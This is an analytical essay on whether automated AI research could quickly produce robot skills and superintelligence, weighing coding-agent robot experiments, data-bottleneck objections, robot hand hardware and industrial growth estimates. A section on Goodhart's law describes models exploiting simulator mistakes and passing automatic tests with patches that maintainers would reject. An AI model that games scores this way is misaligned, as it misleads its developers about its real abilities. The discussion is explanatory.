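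Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested eight coding models in the same software. Each model wrote a program for five simulated tasks, including hanging up a wrench and packing a syringe, and revised it twice after reading reports on how it had failed. The models could use general robot skills as well as code that human experts had written for these particular tasks. Programs written entirely by people succeeded 82% of the time.

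| Model | First program | After one revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 41% | 62% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 74% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33% | 41% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 47% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 39% | 43% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 38% | 43% | 44% |

Several models began at nearly the same level, but Astra and Sonnet 5 barely improved, while Opus 5 nearly doubled its success rate using the same kind of reports. Writing a plausible first program therefore seems to be a different ability from finding out why it failed. The models that improved most also wrote more of their own code. New code made up 12% to 24% of the first programs by Opus 5 (at its highest effort setting), Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, but 4% to 7% of those by Astra, Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4,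 which mostly rearranged what the experts had given them.

Astra's result is surprising because it was among the best models at operating robots directly. Opus 5.5 also scored about the same as Astra on the Remote Labor Index but finished 29 points ahead here. Part of the difference may come from the software that connects a model to its tools. In ENPIRE's tests, Opus 4.7 was less efficient in OpenAI's coding software than in Anthropic's. Chen, Zhu and colleagues used one setup throughout, which may have suited some models better than others.

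A comparison of Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 bears more directly on AI research. Opus 5.5 scored well above Opus 5 in *TasteVal*, although their scores come from different numbers of tasks. Opus 5.5 also wrote better first robot programs. After two revisions, though, its programs scored 77%, compared with 74% to 81% for Opus 5, depending on its reasoning effort. So the model that was better at research got to a good robot program sooner but didn't end up with a better one. This is only one pair of models, and both were already close to the human programs' 82%, which left little room for a difference.

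### Spatial reasoning and the design of feedback

The remaining failures often came from poor spatial reasoning. To pack the syringe, which is 150 millimeters long, a robot has to fit it through an opening 55 millimeters wide. A human-written program treated the syringe as part of the moving arm and planned a path that kept both clear of the container. None of the agents working without the experts' code built anything equivalent, and 17 of their 19 first programs carried or released the syringe lying flat across the opening. The agents eventually learned to turn the syringe upright above the container, but they used fixed heights and retries, which would be less reliable with a different container.

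The form of the feedback made a large difference too. In one set of experiments, Opus 5's programs reached 19% when it learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, and 30% when the feedback gave every object's position in the room's coordinates. They reached 40% when the feedback gave the same positions relative to the objects, such as how far the gripper was from the wrench, and 52% when it also labeled the parts that mattered, such as the wrench's ring. The room coordinates and the relative positions described the same scene, so a model that was better at geometry could have worked out one from the other.

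Reporting the result of every step also helped. When Opus 5 learned only how the whole attempt had ended, it kept correcting the final reach toward the wrench, although the error was in an earlier estimate of where the ring was. Success on that task stayed at 7%. Reports on each skill revealed the error, and success rose to 90%.

Finding the cause of a failure is a research skill, and the same weakness appeared in tests of AI research, where models did much worse without clear scores. The agents were also reluctant to start again, another familiar weakness. Chen, Zhu and colleagues let some agents begin with exact positions from the simulator before they had to rely on cameras. This raised success from 2% to 86% on a threading task but lowered it from 63% to 16% on the wrench task. The agents' wrench programs had succeeded less than 10% of the time even with exact positions, and after the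 switch to cameras, agents tended to patch them instead of reorganizing them. On a kitchen task, success fell from 62% to 33% because the agents had settled on a way of grasping that needed more precision than the cameras could provide.

### How much of this is AI research

ENPIRE is the clearest case of AI research producing a robot skill. Its agents changed a training method, measured the result and kept what worked, as they might when training a language model. A model with better research taste would presumably need fewer runs on the robot to find the same improvements. DexAgent's work is closer to data engineering, which is also a large part of AI research. The Graph-as-Policy agents mostly do robot programming, where knowing how neural networks learn helps less than spatial reasoning, such as picturing a syringe passing through a hole.

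However, people did the research that made these agents effective. They designed DexAgent's four stages, and Astra did far worse without those stages. They also chose what to include in the reports that took Opus 5 from 19% to 52%. ENPIRE's agents came closest to doing this research themselves, because they wrote their own tests and reset routines, but they worked within a plan people had devised. A model that surpassed every human researcher should be good at designing such systems, so current results may understate what it could build. None of these experiments tested this by asking an agent to invent the whole system.

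The costs are modest by the standards of AI research. Chen, Zhu and colleagues estimate that they spent $70,000 on computing and $36,500 on language models for the whole study. An agent edited a program in about 2,500 sessions, so the language-model fees were less than $15 per session. If the first version of a robot program fails, a company can afford to have an agent try many more times, at least in simulation.

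### One skill at a time

Each of these systems mostly produces one skill at a time. ENPIRE's pin policy doesn't cut zip ties, and a graph for wiping a rod doesn't pack groceries. Getting better at its task also doesn't make a policy better at research; as *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out, a robot that grasps more reliably is no better at editing a training script. A coding model that improves at coding may become better at improving itself, but with robots any such feedback has to pass through the agent that does the research.

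The agents' experience of building carries over from one task to the next. After working on the pins, ENPIRE's agents wrote a summary of what they had learned. New agents that read it reached a high success rate on the graphics card, although they had none of the earlier recordings or trained networks. DexAgent's library similarly reuses earlier work, which roughly halves the time needed for a new video. This makes each new skill easier to build, but it doesn't give any robot a general skill.

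Building skills quickly enough could make up for much of that lack of generality. At 2.2 hours per video, one copy of DexAgent could turn videos of 1,000 household chores into simulated demonstrations in about three months, and 100 copies could do it in about a day. This estimate excludes the time needed to train the policies and test them on robots, and assumes the chores are no harder than those in the 100 videos. A single policy trained on all the demonstrations might also handle chores that weren't in the videos, though Wang and colleagues' results don't show whether it would.

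LeRobot's *Unfolding Robotics* describes how people trained a two-armed robot to fold a crumpled T-shirt with a 90% success rate. This took eight robot setups, about 131 hours of demonstrations and more than 5,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, spread over dozens of training runs. ENPIRE's agents already do the kind of work those training runs required, on the same number of robots. An agent like DexAgent might replace most of the demonstrations with a few videos if it could simulate a T-shirt well enough, but DexAgent's closest result on a real robot is knotting a rope, which it did half the time. The agents would also need a way to reset the task and judge the result. A robot can easily crumple a shirt again, but Sunday needed two people to judge a fold.

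## The objection that new skills need real-world practice

ENPIRE's agents could practise cutting zip ties because researchers had given them robots and a supply of zip ties. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that an AI working inside a data center would have nothing comparable for most of the skills it lacks. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, accepts that AI may take over AI research and that superintelligence is possible. He denies that the one would quickly lead to the other, for four reasons:

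- An AI cannot get good at most things without practice.
- AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things.
- Learning more from each example would not help, because for most tasks the relevant data does not exist.
- Companies cannot simulate the missing data. An AI can't score attempts at a task it doesn't yet understand, and some of the relevant facts come into being only when people buy and sell.

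He concludes that AI will become superintelligent in every domain only as companies use it throughout the economy, which he expects to be slow and expensive. He is arguing against premise 4, that an AI can quickly get whatever data, feedback and equipment it still lacks.

### Practice and the records it leaves

Reed cites the jaggedness of current models as evidence that new skills need real-world practice. Models can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam, yet they are not close to being able to practise law, and they lose at tic-tac-toe. He attributes this unevenness to uneven training data and sees no reason for it to end once AI automates AI research. He also thinks that if reinforcement learning taught skills that transfer widely to other domains, AI companies would have shown it by now.

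The experiments on small models mostly support Reed. But since he wrote in May 2026, GPT-6 Astra has outscored the best robot policies on a set of simulated tasks, although OpenAI has not described training it on robots. An AI clearly needs practice at something, but it may not need practice at the exact task, at least for a slow first attempt.

His claim about missing data depends on the difference between describing a task and doing it. Programs are text, so the web has finished examples of programmers' work. For most other jobs, people have written advice and commentary but left no record of the steps. Reed compares learning from this to training AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess and Go program, on chess commentary instead of games. He also says that Claude writes persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it, because its training favored advice that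 looks good over advice that wins.

To show how much the records matter, Reed imagines that the internet had never existed. He guesses that companies would then have needed tens of billions of hours of human labor to get models to code as well as they do now. Twenty billion hours is about ten million years of full-time work. He believes companies lack comparable records for most tasks other than coding.

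Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes Interconnects, similarly argues that researchers solve a domain when they focus on it. He also points out that the systems that most surpassed people, such as the Go program AlphaGo, trained in environments that consisted entirely of one game. *Human, All Too Human*, a post on LessWrong, adds that human data might bring AI to human level but no further. To learn what people don't know, an AI has to try things and find out whether they worked.

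AI companies do have one large source of practice in the more than a billion people who use their models. When a lawyer asks for a lease, rejects a clause and accepts the next version, the company gets an attempt, a correction and a result. Reed acknowledges this for coding and for some marketing, communications and legal work. But most sessions end before anyone knows the outcome, so the company can see that the lawyer accepted the lease but not whether it held up in a dispute two years later.

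The most valuable records are often off limits too. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), AI companies today win business customers by promising never to train on their data. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI companies to resist this, perhaps by subsidizing customers who share their sessions and withholding the best models from those who refuse.

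### What a better learner could do with little data

Sample efficiency is another name for the data efficiency in Lifland's argument. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's cars needed. So a much better learning algorithm is possible, and an AI superhuman at research might find it.

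Reed doubts that companies have a strong record here, because he thinks most gains in training efficiency came from better data. This fits Patel and Han's finding that data contributed more than model design. Reed also argues that a learner that gets a thousand times as much from each example still learns nothing if it has no relevant data.

But the amount of relevant data is rarely zero. An AI that has to fold a new kind of shirt can draw on written instructions, video and recordings of robots folding other clothes. Where there is no data, a much more efficient learner would need so little practice that a company could arrange it in one building. Reed would still be right that the practice has to happen in the real world, but it wouldn't have to wait for AI to spread through the economy.

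Forethought gives the fullest published reply to the data objection. It argues that the algorithm used to train a network generalizes well, even though the trained network generalizes badly. A network trained on chess can't play Go, for example, but AlphaZero's algorithm can train a network to play either game. Similarly, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was developed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. On this view, an AI would only need to invent a learning method good enough to pick up each job quickly, rather than master every job inside the data center.

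Reed anticipates a version of this reply and asks how the AI could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a diverse set of real problems to try them on. Forethought proposes developing an algorithm on coding and mathematics, then testing it on very different digital tasks, such as playing World of Warcraft, using specialist accounting software and navigating convoluted government computer systems, plus a few real-world tasks. Researchers would keep revising the algorithm until it did well on tasks they had not used to develop it.

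Both sides appeal to evolution. Reed says that evolution had a diverse set of problems to work with. Forethought says that evolution shaped human learning for hunting on the savanna, yet people can learn string theory. That transfer is impressive, but it went from the physical world to abstract work, and an AI in a data center would have to go from abstract work to the physical world. The AlphaZero example is also limited. The program still had to play an enormous number of games of Go, which it could do because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. The example therefore shows that one algorithm can learn two domains, but not that it can learn the second from a few examples.

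If the AI does invent such a learner, the learner could train on recordings of people at work. Forethought estimates that 1,000 people in each job, recording their screens and wearing cameras, would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. The main uncertainty is whether employers would allow the recording, because their data may be what keeps them ahead of competitors. Forethought expects AI companies to pay well for the data, or to train a private model for each employer that no competitor can use.

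Some of these deals could fail even if everyone would gain from them. In Forethought's example, three companies make the bread, butter and cheese for an industry's sandwiches and earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9, or $3 per company. But if only two sell, the industry earns $5 and the third company can demand $4 of it, so each company would rather hold out while the other two sell. Forethought still guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion.

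In a less hopeful example, Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera, narrated the work and answered the AI's questions, he would expect months of recording before training could begin. He thinks the first round would fail and researchers would then need time to learn how to use this new kind of data. Delays like these could add several years to the process. Nobody can settle this disagreement yet, because it concerns how well an AI that doesn't exist would learn from messy recordings.

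Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls robotics an algorithms problem because people learn to steer existing robots with very little training. He argues that an AI that could learn as well as a person would largely solve robotics, and that companies collect data from a thousand homes only because they lack such an AI. But he finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover the necessary algorithm, which people have sought for most of a century. A reader replied in a comment that AI only has to speed up the usual research, so a discovery 5 to 15 years away at the ordinary pace might take one to three years.

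If Patel is right, one breakthrough could lead to skill in many domains at once, whereas on Reed's account it would help only in domains where someone had also gathered the data. Patel's account seems closer to the truth for folding shirts, since the missing practice is easy to describe and a company can pay for it.

Forethought grants more of the data objection when it applies to AI research itself. Models learned today's methods from millions of human-written posts and programs, but nobody will have written tutorials for a method that an AI has just invented. An AI that needs many examples might therefore become worse at research as it moves beyond human methods. It could generate its own teaching material, but this would take time and computing power. Forethought would be surprised if all such data problems more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion.

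### When a score stops measuring a skill

Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Suppose an AI company wants a model that can run restaurants and tests each version on 100 simulated restaurants. The numbers below are made up.

| Version | What the model learned | Simulated restaurants that make a profit | Real restaurants that would make a profit |
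|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | To order the right amount of food | 55% | 55% |
| 3 | That simulated diners never mind waiting | 75% | 55% |
| 4 | That simulated diners accept any price | 95% | 55% |

The second version is a real improvement. The next two exploit mistakes in the simulator, so the score rises by 40 points but the model gets no better at running restaurants. Researchers who saw only the simulated results would think progress was continuing at a good pace.

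A small number of real restaurants would reveal the mistake. If the true success rate were 95%, there would be a 91% chance that at least nine out of ten restaurants made a profit. If it were 55%, the chance would be only 2%. So a company needs far less real-world data to check a simulator than to train a model without one. But it would have to wait, perhaps for a year, to see whether the restaurants made money, and then find out what the simulator had got wrong.

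As evidence that this happens to AI, Reed cites a finding about SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem and writes a patch, a set of changes meant to fix it. Epoch AI explains that an automatic grader then runs one set of tests to check that the patch fixes the problem and another to check that existing features still work.

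METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared this grader with the maintainers who decide what goes into the software. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

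The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human patches, so their judgments differed considerably from the original ones. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the grader's, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches broke other code or failed to fix the problem, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

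This supports Reed's general point, but he goes too far when he infers that scores can rise without acceptance rising at all. The maintainers' scores rose too, though probably more slowly than the grader's. The step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 fits his description best, because the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60 out of 95 while the number that maintainers would accept barely changed. The next Claude model in the study, Sonnet 4.5, improved mainly in code quality.

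METR also warns against treating the gap as a limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. Four maintainers were enough to reveal the grader's weakness, and a company could try to correct it by paying many more to grade its models' work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that a project's own automatic tests can also be too strict, because the programmer sometimes wrote them for one particular fix.

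Lambert sees the same gap in AI research. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* describes a long-standing difference between models that look more accurate on paper and models that users find more productive. Agents can already lower a single error score, but he thinks the best researchers make many ideas work together and watch many measures at once. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, told Der Spiegel (2026) that AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results. An AI that surpassed every human researcher would presumably have overcome these weaknesses in its own field, but Reed asks how it would recognize a good result in a field it had never worked in.

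### Facts that exist only in a market

Reed's other argument against simulation comes from the economists Friedrich Hayek and, before him, Ludwig von Mises. People reveal what they want by what they buy, and nobody can look up this information beforehand because it doesn't exist until they choose. Reed suspects that even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator could not produce it. He compares the AI to himself playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He plans his strategy alone for weeks, and the other players make his plan useless within minutes.

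The argument is weaker for established products. A shop can make a good estimate of next month's white shirt sales from last year's, so a rough simulation could still teach an AI to order stock sensibly. The simulation would be much less useful for a new product, or when competitors change their prices in response.

Robot developers can check their work against physics, which doesn't change in response to a company's plans. If a simulator gets the stiffness of cloth wrong, somebody can measure a real shirt and correct the error, much as Astra corrected the weight of the metal rod, and the correction will still be right next year. An accurate model of a market, by contrast, may become wrong as soon as a company acts on it.

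Customers' preferences matter a little in robotics, because people like their shirts folded in different ways. But a customer can show the robot the fold they want, and Sunday's network needed only one demonstration to learn a new fold.

### Learning on the job

If a model could keep learning after its release, its developer wouldn't need all the practice data in advance. Patel thinks such learning will be the main source of progress once AI reaches human level, and calls the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Many copies of a model would do different jobs, and the developer would combine what they learned into a shared model.

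Reed names Patel and the AI researcher Herbie Bradley as forerunners of his view. Reed quotes Bradley's warning against treating AI companies as "a black box separate from the world" in which AI can improve without outside help. He also credits Bradley with the idea that AI may change the work itself. When an AI takes over part of a job, the rest may become a different job, and a company can learn what that job involves only by having models at work there.

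This is partly a concession to Reed, because it makes deployment a source of ability. But deployment might not be slow. Elsewhere in the comment on Patel's post, the reader suggests that a group of AI copies could learn a job faster than a person even if it needed 1,000 times as much experience. If a person needs a year, 10,000 copies could collect the required 1,000 years of experience in about five weeks. The reader makes an exception for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

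Patel expects slower progress. In December 2025 he predicted that companies would soon release early versions of continual learning but might need another 5 to 10 years to reach human level. He also expects diminishing returns, because the first 1,000 copies working as consultants would learn a lot and the next 1,000 much less.

Current agents can leave notes for later ones, but Patel doubts that notes are enough. He imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each one tries to play, then writes advice for the next. He argues that no student will play well on the first attempt, however long the line, because the skill has to build up in one person's brain. Astra's notes helped a weaker model in Jia and colleagues' experiments. But that model could stop to measure and think, whereas a fast fold, like playing the saxophone, depends more on practised movement.

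Companies are working on the problem. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Axios in January 2026 that Google was exploring whether models can keep learning "out in the wild" after training. Clark describes Noeri, a start-up that has raised $110 million to build models that learn continually from an organization's own data.

Continual learning would also put a company at a disadvantage if it kept a model internal. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. If models learned mainly on the job, a competitor with a weaker public model would have had those four months to catch up. Companies would then have a reason to deploy their models quickly rather than keep them in the isolated data center that Reed criticizes.

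### Chip design, companies and robots

The objection applies with different force to different domains, depending on how cheaply an AI can find out whether it succeeded. Suppose it thinks it has found a way to raise a success rate from 50% to 55%. By the usual statistical standard, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement it would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

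attempts with the old method and as many with the new one. A chip designer could run many of these attempts at once in software. At Memo's pace, a single folding robot would take about five days. For a management method, the AI would need more than 3,000 companies and perhaps a year.

| Domain | Typical check of success | What the check can miss | Force of Reed's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Software tests whether a circuit gives the right results and meets its targets for speed and power | Faults that appear only in finished chips, and whether anyone wants to buy them | Weak for design, stronger for manufacturing |
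| Robot manipulation | Cameras or people inspect the result within minutes | Unfamiliar homes, objects and fabrics | Moderate, because a company can arrange the practice itself |
| Running a company | Customers and competitors determine profits over months or years | Luck, and what would have happened under another plan | Strong |

An AI can practise chip design on a computer and get much of the feedback it needs there, as it can when writing kernels. Reed's TSMC example is about chip manufacturing, where much of the knowledge is in the heads of experienced workers and the company has little reason to share it. An AI could therefore become excellent at laying out circuits long before it could run a chip factory. It would also need outside information to predict which chips customers will want in three years.

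Reed's strongest example is running a company, because nobody can run the same company twice to find out whether a merger was a mistake. Some parts of the job give quick feedback, such as choosing between two advertisements, and an AI could practise those on a large website within hours. Reed suggests that AI companies might respond by entering one industry after another and running businesses themselves. They would then get the data without having to persuade anyone to share it, but they would need a lot of money and would still have to wait for each business's results.

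Robot manipulation needs real practice, and Reed is right that reading about shirts is no substitute. But a company could get that practice without putting robots into thousands of workplaces. Reed mentions in a footnote that an AI company could build factories and pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. For laundry, it would need robots, a large supply of clothes, and enough different homes that the robot can work in an unfamiliar one. Sunday's network usually succeeded in unfamiliar settings after only part of the company's pretraining, so it needed a large but limited amount of variety. An AI with a better learning algorithm would need less, and could start practising as soon as it had the robots.

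## Limits set by robot hardware and physical testing

An AI that learned much faster than current systems would still need robots to practise on. Those robots would have to be physically capable of the work, new designs would take time to test, and a handful of prototypes would change little outside the laboratory. Greater intelligence would ease these limits, but it might not remove any of them immediately.

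### Hands that can feel and grip

Inference Magazine argues that even with perfect simulations and the best possible learning algorithm, existing robots could not do everything people can. Much of its argument is about hands. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while the two robot hands it compares had 17 and 94 touch sensors. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 could carry 9 kilograms and the Shadow Dexterous Hand 4.

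Electric motors are one reason robot hands have trouble sensing touch. A very small motor produces little force and a lot of heat, so designisers usually add gears. According to *NEO’s Hands* (2026) by 1X, which makes a home robot called NEO, gear ratios of 100:1 or 200:1 are common, and friction in such gears absorbs the force of a touch before it reaches the motor. The hand can push on a lid without detecting how hard the lid pushes back. 1X instead puts the motors in the forearm and connects them to the fingers by tendons, with gear ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1.

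The table shows what newer robot hands can do. Most of the figures come from the hands' makers. The sources are 1X, Honda's *Multi-Fingered Hand*, RoboticsTomorrow's *AI Robotmaker Sharpa Reaches Key Milestone With Mass Production* (2025) and the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). A force of 50 newtons is roughly the weight of 5 kilograms.

| Hand | Touch sensing | Force | Durability or price |
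|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | 288 channels across fingers and palm, plus a force sensor in each fingertip | 50 newtons at a fingertip | 450,000 test cycles |
| Sharpa Wave | More than 1,000 measuring points in each fingertip | 20 newtons at a fingertip | – |
| BrainCo Revo 3 | Fingertips and the whole palm | 70 newtons of grip | – |
| 1X NEO | Fingertips and other surfaces | 45 newtons at a finger | Wrist joints tested beyond 2 million cycles |
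| Unitree Dex5-S | Only in the Pro version | – | About $6,500 |

The essay's sensor counts are out of date, since five Sharpa fingertips have more than 5,000 measuring points in total. Strength seems to have improved less. Honda's durability tests included lifting 5 kilograms 24,000 times. That weight is a quarter of what an average man can lift with one hand, although Honda's hand may be able to lift more.

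1X, which has a product to sell, says its hands remove the "hardware ceiling" and leave data as the only barrier. Other companies are more cautious. Sharpa says general-purpose dexterity that can compete with people in the real world is "still far off" (quoted in Asian Robotics Review, *Impatient for Results?*). Pras Velagapudi, Agility Robotics' technology chief, says the barrier is "production-grade reliability at scale" (quoted in Instrumental, *How Much Complexity Do Humanoid Hands Need for Manufacturing?*). Competition among Chinese suppliers is lowering prices, but developers have yet to show that multi-fingered hands can do industrial work reliably at a competitive cost (Wang, 2026, *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof*).

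Better sensors also create a new shortage of data. The web has plenty of video but almost no recordings of touch. Mu Yao, a researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told DoNews that attempts to build touch datasets with several institutions had been heartbreaking, and that he had turned to simulation instead (*机器人补上“最后一厘米”，触觉的战争打响了*, 2026). An AI that learned more from each example would ease this shortage.

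An AI might be able to do physical work without a human-like hand. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that hardware is not what holds robots back. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Engineers can also change the task to suit the machine, for example by fixing a screwdriver directly to a robot's arm.

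However, *Robot Dexterity* (Jenny Read, 2024) warns that a successful demonstration under human control does not prove that the hardware suits the task, because the human brain works around a machine's limitations. An AI that surpassed people at everything could presumably compensate for those limitations just as well, but one that surpassed them only at research might need better hardware.

How much touch sensing matters depends on the job. Memo already folds shirts, so robots can do laundry without thousands of touch sensors. Rich Walker, a director of Shadow Robot, suggests unscrewing lids as a test of progress. The hand has to grip a medicine bottle, twist, detect whether the lid has moved, and recover if it slips, while its fingers block the camera's view.

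### Research that wears out its prototypes

Jenny Read directs a program to build better robot hands at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Robot Dexterity* says the program began in 2024 and now has £94 million. ARIA has funded 26 teams, whose projects include artificial muscles, electronic skins, new motors, simulators, and software that designs hands automatically.

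Her plan has seven steps: specify a task, design a hand for it, build the components, test the components, check the whole design in simulation, build the hand, and test it on the task. An AI could do the design and simulation steps on a computer. ARIA's *Robot Dexterity Call for proposals* (2024) allowed teams to do only those steps, but ARIA would then pair them with people who could build their designs. For touch sensors, ARIA planned to start with several competing technologies, test them early, and continue only with the most promising.

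TACTO, a skin for robot fingertips made by Touchlab, measures how force is spread across the fingertip so that the robot can detect when an object is about to slip. In one experiment, a robot with this skin held a piece of melting ice, which kept getting harder to grip. But as Touchlab's founder, Zaki Hussein, explains in ARIA's *Giving robot hands a sense of slip* (2026), touch sensors can do well in a laboratory and still lack durability or repeatability. Touchlab has tested its fingertip through more than a million contacts, and gives it a replaceable outer layer because the surface wears out.

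Wear tests are slow. *MIDAS Hand* (2026) reports a test of 5,143 grasps in two hours, or one every 1.4 seconds. At that pace, a million grasps take 16 days. A household robot that grasped something every six seconds for 16 hours a day would make about 17.5 million grasps in five years, so testing five years' use would take more than nine months.

Engineers could compare 100 designs by testing 100 robot hands side by side, but each hand would take just as long to reach its 17-millionth grasp. If every design failed after eight months, the next set would have to start from zero. Engineers can shorten a test with heavier loads or faster movements, but the extra heat and force may cause failures that ordinary use would not.

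Better simulation could reduce the number of design rounds, because an AI that predicted wear accurately could reject most bad designs before anyone built them. Inference Magazine accepts that AI would cut the number of rounds, but points out that the models still need data from real experiments and that a simulation is an imperfect substitute for a month of intense use. This is a bigger problem for new materials, such as a newly invented robot skin, because they lack the years of wear records that exist for steel and rubber. An AI that needed robots quickly might therefore build its first ones from ordinary parts.

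ARIA's timetable gives some idea of how quickly robot hardware develops without superhuman help. *ARIA Robot Dexterity* describes a three-year project to build a hand from soft artificial muscles for other researchers to evaluate. The whole program aimed for a major advance within five years. After two years, it has produced promising components, and ARIA is looking for a partner to help turn them into complete products, under a two-year contract that could be extended by two years.

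### How slow tests change the forecast

A variation on the *AI 2027* arithmetic shows how much slow tests could matter. In the forecast, AI does the 95 human-only years of work before superintelligence in about 0.16 years. Suppose that 10 of those years are physical tests, which AI can speed up only fivefold. These two numbers are invented, and the forecast's last step covers only cognitive tasks, so this is an illustration and not a rival forecast. The other 85 years go as fast as before:

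time = 85 × (1/250 − 1/2000) / ln 8 + 10/5 ≈ 0.14 + 2 ≈ 2.1 years

The step now takes about 13 times as long, although nearly nine tenths of the work is unchanged. The next table varies the two invented numbers.

| Human-only years of physical tests, out of 95 | AI doubles their speed | AI makes them 5 times as fast | AI makes them 50 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 years | 0.4 years | 0.2 years |
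| 10 | 5.1 years | 2.1 years | 0.3 years |
| 30 | 15.1 years | 6.1 years | 0.7 years |

Physical testing takes up nearly all of the total time. If the AI did everything else another ten times faster, the total would fall only from 2.14 years to 2.01. Running the tests 50 times as fast, instead of five, would cut the total to about four months. Needing only one year's worth of tests, instead of ten, would have the same effect.

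Whether a fivefold or a fiftyfold speed-up is more realistic depends on what the AI is testing. When it trains a new policy for an existing robot, a trial takes a couple of minutes and many robots can run trials at once. If the AI also chose its experiments ten times as well as people do, a fiftyfold speed-up would be plausible. But choosing a better design doesn't shorten a nine-month wear test on a new artificial muscle, so even a fivefold speed-up might require the AI to get the design nearly right on the first attempt.

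### From AI-directed workers to robots that build robots

Even a perfect robot design still has to be manufactured in quantity. In *The industrial explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages in which production might grow after AI surpasses people at cognitive work.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. For example, it could watch through an assembly worker's camera, explain which part to fit next and point out mistakes. This needs no robots, and Davidson and Hadshar think it could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In a reply to the essay, David Manheim objects that this estimate assumes a normal distribution of worker quality, in which hardly anyone is far better than average. If the best workers are many times better, the gains could be larger. Larger gains seem most likely in work such as diagnosing a faulty machine, where the best people excel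 because they know what to do. Instructions would help less where the best workers have faster or steadier hands.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with current physical technology, the robots and their factories could double in number about once a year. The third stage is atomically precise manufacturing, in which tiny machines assemble products at the scale of atoms. This stage is much more speculative because nobody has built such machines. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling at this stage in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

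Growth would accelerate as the robots improved. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, and the growth rate doubles after every d doublings. After six such steps the doubling time would be less than a week, and reaching that point would take

d × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32) ≈ 2d years

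This is about two years if d is 1 and ten years if d is 5. The slower case would involve 30 doublings, a billionfold increase, so energy or materials might well run out first.

Binder reaches a similar estimate for the second stage by a different method. The US government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder used the 2017 tables to calculate how fast these industries could expand together if machines supplied the labor and the economy reinvested its output. Production would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If the economy reinvested only half its output, production would double every 20 months. The calculation is conservative in assuming no new technology, but it also assumes an AI that can do every remote job and can therefore operate robots. An AI that was superhuman only at AI research might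 not be able to do this.

Another reader of Inference Magazine's essay expects a slower start, with people building the first factories and doing the physical part of the research. The loop would gradually speed up until it could run without them. "Factories and power plants take years to build", the reader writes, at least for humans. Binder's figures for the transition are closer to this than his annual doubling suggests. He expects total economic production to take several years to double at first, and electricity generation to take about four. They disagree more about whether existing robots are good enough to begin with, which the reader doubts.

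80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* cites a slower estimate from Epoch AI, in which a standard growth model predicts that the economy would grow by 30% a year if a general-purpose robot cost less than $10,000. At that rate, the economy would double every 2.6 years, compared with every few decades now.

Output of capable robots is still very small. People's Daily Online's *Getting a grip* (2026) reports that China sold about 19,200 dexterous hands in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024, and that an industry research institute expects sales of 70,200 in 2026 and over 430,000 by 2030. At two hands per robot, 70,200 hands would be enough for only about 35,000 robots. 1X said in July that it had made hundreds of its new hands and had the capacity to make 10,000 this year.

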